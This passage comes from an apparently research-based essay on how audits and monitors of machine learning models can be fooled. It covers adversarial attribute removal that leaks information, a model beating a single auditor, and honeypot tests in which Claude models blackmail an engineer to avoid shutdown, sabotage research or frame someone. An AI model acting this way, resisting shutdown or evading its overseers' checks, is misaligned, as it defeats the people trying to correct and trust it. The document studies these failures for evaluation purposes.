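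Adversarial training did remove some information. When the encoder had trained without an auditor, a fresh auditor predicted race with 64.5% accuracy. The excess over chance therefore fell from 14.5 points to 6, a reduction of 59%, while the training auditor's score would have suggested 93%. In the other experiments, the training auditor also ended near 50%, but the encoder lost a smaller share of the information:

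| Main task and attribute | Fresh auditor, no adversarial training | Fresh auditor, after adversarial training | Reduction in excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

Fresh auditors still reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy when Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested them entirely on tweets from the encoder's own training set, so overfitting doesn't explain the remaining leakage. In the five-part accounting of violations, the leakage the training auditor missed belongs mainly to V₃ − V₂, the gap between the worst violation and what the auditor found.

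### Why one auditor is easier to beat than all of them

If a representation contains no information about race, no classifier can predict race from it better than chance. Adversarial training checks only whether one classifier, with its current parameters, can beat chance.

Suppose the representation is a single number, +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the auditor has learned that positive numbers mean the first group. The encoder can make every prediction wrong by swapping the signs. Once the auditor has learned the new rule, the encoder can swap them back. The auditor might be right only half the time on average, but a fresh classifier trained on any frozen version of the encoder would be right every time. As in the two-policy game, the final model can fail the constraint even if the average over training satisfies it.

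Elazar and Goldberg don't show that their encoder behaved this way, and they describe the gap between the auditors as surprising. They did find that tweets that the fresh auditors consistently classified correctly by the author's race contained rarer words than tweets on which the auditors were split. Training may have updated the representations of rare words too seldom to remove their associations with one group.

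They also tried stronger training auditors. The table shows the fresh auditor's accuracy for race on the sentiment task, and for gender and age on the mention task:

| Training auditor | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 8,000 hidden units instead of 300 | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| λ = 1.5 instead of 1 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
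| Five auditors at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Five auditors with different random starting points reduced leakage for all three attributes, possibly because each relied on different features. The largest auditor reduced leakage of gender but left age as easy to predict as with no auditor. More pressure sometimes made results worse. At λ = 3, leakage of race rose to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the main classifier could no longer predict sentiment better than chance. The main task also failed to train with ten auditors.

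### Leakage that exists in only one sample

A fresh auditor can also overstate how much information remains after training. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-authored, repeated the gender and age experiments and also tested the fresh auditors on text from other sources. After adversarial training, the auditors predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5% on new authors from the original collection. On other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, their accuracy for gender ranged from 48.3% to 52.6%. Their accuracy for age was close to 50% on two of three new sources but 55.1% on blogs.

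The same thing happened when the encoder had trained without an auditor. Accuracy at predicting age fell from 67.9% on the original collection to between 50.3% and 51.0% on other data. The auditors had apparently learned coincidences specific to one set of tweets. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such leakage would not bias the model's decisions on new samples.

This conclusion goes slightly beyond the experiment, because the researchers didn't train new auditors on the other sources. Age may show up differently in hotel reviews than in tweets, and an auditor trained on reviews might have detected it. The researchers also didn't retest race, for which the original study had a result on unseen tweets, though from the same collection. Still, the experiment shows that a fresh auditor also needs fresh data. Ideally, it would be trained on one sample not used to train the learner and tested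 on another, from the setting where the developer plans to use the model.

### Different methods give different answers

A new auditor of the same design may share the old one's weaknesses. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, removed gender from word representations by training against auditors that used kernels. A kernel lets a simple classifier draw curved boundaries, and each kernel allows different curves. Before the removal, auditors with every kernel predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. After training against a polynomial kernel, an auditor with the same kernel and settings managed only 59%. Other auditors gave very different results on representations from the same method:

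| Fresh auditor | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid kernel | 49% |
| Linear | 55% |
| Laplace kernel | 93% |
| Gaussian kernel | 96% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97% |
| Polynomial kernel with other settings | 98% |

The sigmoid auditor worked almost perfectly on the original representations but found nothing after training, even though nearly all the information was still there. An auditor that developers have validated on an untreated model can therefore fail on a trained one. This is also why the brute-force check in the subgroup game was informative. It didn't rely on the regression that set the penalties.

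The auditor's strength also matters. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that people who receive supposedly fair data could recover protected attributes if their models were more powerful than those used to hide the attributes. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, tested this in 110,000 model fits, using software that automatically searches for a good classifier. They concluded that many methods have serious trouble removing sensitive information, even when their representations look fair at first.

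Gradient reversal can fail almost completely on a larger network. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to diagnose chest X-rays while trying to hide the patient's sex. They measured leakage as the chance that an auditor gives a random man's image a higher "male" score than a random woman's, so 0.5 is guessing. The strongest auditor scored 0.96 to 0.98 when nothing was done to hide sex, and still about 0.95 after gradient reversal. Another method, which directly aligns the distributions of the two groups' representations, reduced this to between 0.62 and 0.64 with little loss of diagnostic performance.

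Parikh and colleagues used several kinds of auditor and trained them on patients set aside for that purpose. In a smaller comparison of many removal methods, one method left linear auditors near chance, but nonlinear ones scored 0.83 to 0.91. Methods that added random noise could pass when the auditor had one noisy copy of each representation, but failed when it had several, because averaging the copies cancels much of the noise. An audit should therefore give the auditor at least as much access as a real adversary would have.

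Newer methods aim to block nonlinear auditors too, but they also lose some useful information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that an attribute becomes steadily harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions of the representation. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures how much useful information is lost as an attribute is removed. When Parikh and colleagues tried the Obliviator method on X-rays, the auditors' scores fell to about 0.5, but the diagnostic score also fell, from 0.84 to about 0.75. They ran each setting only once and don't treat the result as a general limitation. A model that gave every patient the same output would also pass the audit, so a developer has to report usefulness alongside leakage.

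Simai and Ravfogel (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which no auditor could recover a removed attribute. Their network compresses a representation into a code and rebuilds the original from the code and the attribute. Under their assumptions, removal is complete if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the attribute across the whole population. But a developer has only a finite sample, so they still need an audit to judge whether the code is independent.

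Complete removal can also be the wrong goal. Parikh and colleagues altered Dutch census data to widen the difference between the shares of men and women in high-level jobs. Removing sex from the representation cut the gap in positive predictions from 30 percentage points to 1, but raised the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31. If the intended rule is equalized odds, this model has a large V₄ − V₃ even if no auditor can recover sex from its representation.

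### Training on cases that resemble the test

Behavioral tests of language models have a similar problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful actions by Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios. Its main measure was the average rate of misbehavior across three honeypots, or staged opportunities to misbehave, in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time.

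The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts from similar scenarios in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. This reduced the misbehavior rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its ethics and values, and deleted the instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and a dataset roughly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

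Training on the honeypot-like scenarios didn't improve results on a separate automated assessment that covered a wider range of misbehavior. It mostly removed the honeypot failures that had been evidence of a broader problem. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Training generalized better from a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the honeypots, the assistant faces the dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice conversations produced as much improvement as the largest honeypot dataset, which was about 28 times larger. The resulting model also had the best overall score on the separate assessment of misaligned behavior.

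The explanations in the advice were essential. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the honeypot rate was 19%. But this comparison used the honeypots, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement on the separate assessment came from better reasoning rather than the change of situation.

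In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post on the same work, also compares released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. This fits the experimental results, but the models also differ in many other ways.

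Models that behave well on training cases can still show different values on other cases. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could still generalise differently, so a test made only of cases like those in the fine-tuning data might not distinguish them.

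### How reuse turns a held-out auditor into a training auditor

An auditor can influence the learner without supplying a gradient. If a developer trains several models, audits them all and keeps the one with the best score, the audit partly determines the final parameters.

Part of the resulting error comes from chance. Suppose 20 models each break a rule in 10% of cases, their failures are independent, and the audit checks 200 cases per model. The measured rates will vary by about 2 percentage points around 10%, and the lowest of the 20 will typically be about 6%. A new audit of the chosen model would find about 10%.

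A larger audit reduces this error. For k models that the developer fixed in advance and n independent audit cases, a standard bound on how far any true violation rate can exceed its measured rate is

√(ln(k/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 2,000 cases and 95% confidence, this is 2.7 points for one model and 3.9 points for 20. Reuse costs more when each result shapes the next model. If the developer makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row based on the audit, there are about a million possible final models, and the bound rises to 6.5 points. A developer who reads the failed cases and writes training data to fix them learns far more than a yes or a no, so even this bound would no longer apply.

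The other part of the error doesn't shrink with more cases. Suppose all 20 models break the rule equally often, but the audit can recognise violations by only 19 of them. The twentieth gets a perfect score, so the developer chooses it, and a larger audit would only make this choice more certain. The developer's selection has the same effect as reinforcement learning had in the lie-detector experiments.

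This happens in ordinary research. Elazar and Goldberg tried 14 settings of the training auditor and chose the best by the fresh auditor's score, so the lowest leakage figures are probably slightly optimistic. Kutasov and colleagues tested many versions of their datasets on the same honeypots, and call this iteration one of the most important parts of the work. A fall from 22% to 3% is probably too large to be luck, but small differences between the best versions are weak evidence that one is better than another. Kutasov and colleagues also recommend revising a fix until it generalises to a held-out evaluation, which gradually makes that evaluation less independent.

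A developer can limit the problem by using one set of audits to guide training and saving another for a single final check. If the model fails that check and the developer retrains it in response, the next version needs a new set of audits for its final check.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor that has never influenced training checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no violations. If it recognises every violation, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If it recognises only half, the bound doubles to about 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector flagged 2% of one large model's spontaneous lies. At that detection rate, up to half of all cases could be violations and the auditor might still find none in 300.

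As with the lie detectors, the relevant detection rate is for violations the trained model still commits, and measuring it requires another auditor. A second auditor helps only if it catches violations the first one misses. If two auditors each recognise half of all violations independently, together they recognise 75%, and the bound in the example falls from 2% to 1.3%, but if both recognise the same half, the bound stays at 2%.

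The bound also applies only to cases like those in the audit, not to those a determined attacker would choose. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this describes performance on their current tests, and that they can't rule out that the model would take harmful actions on its own in other situations.
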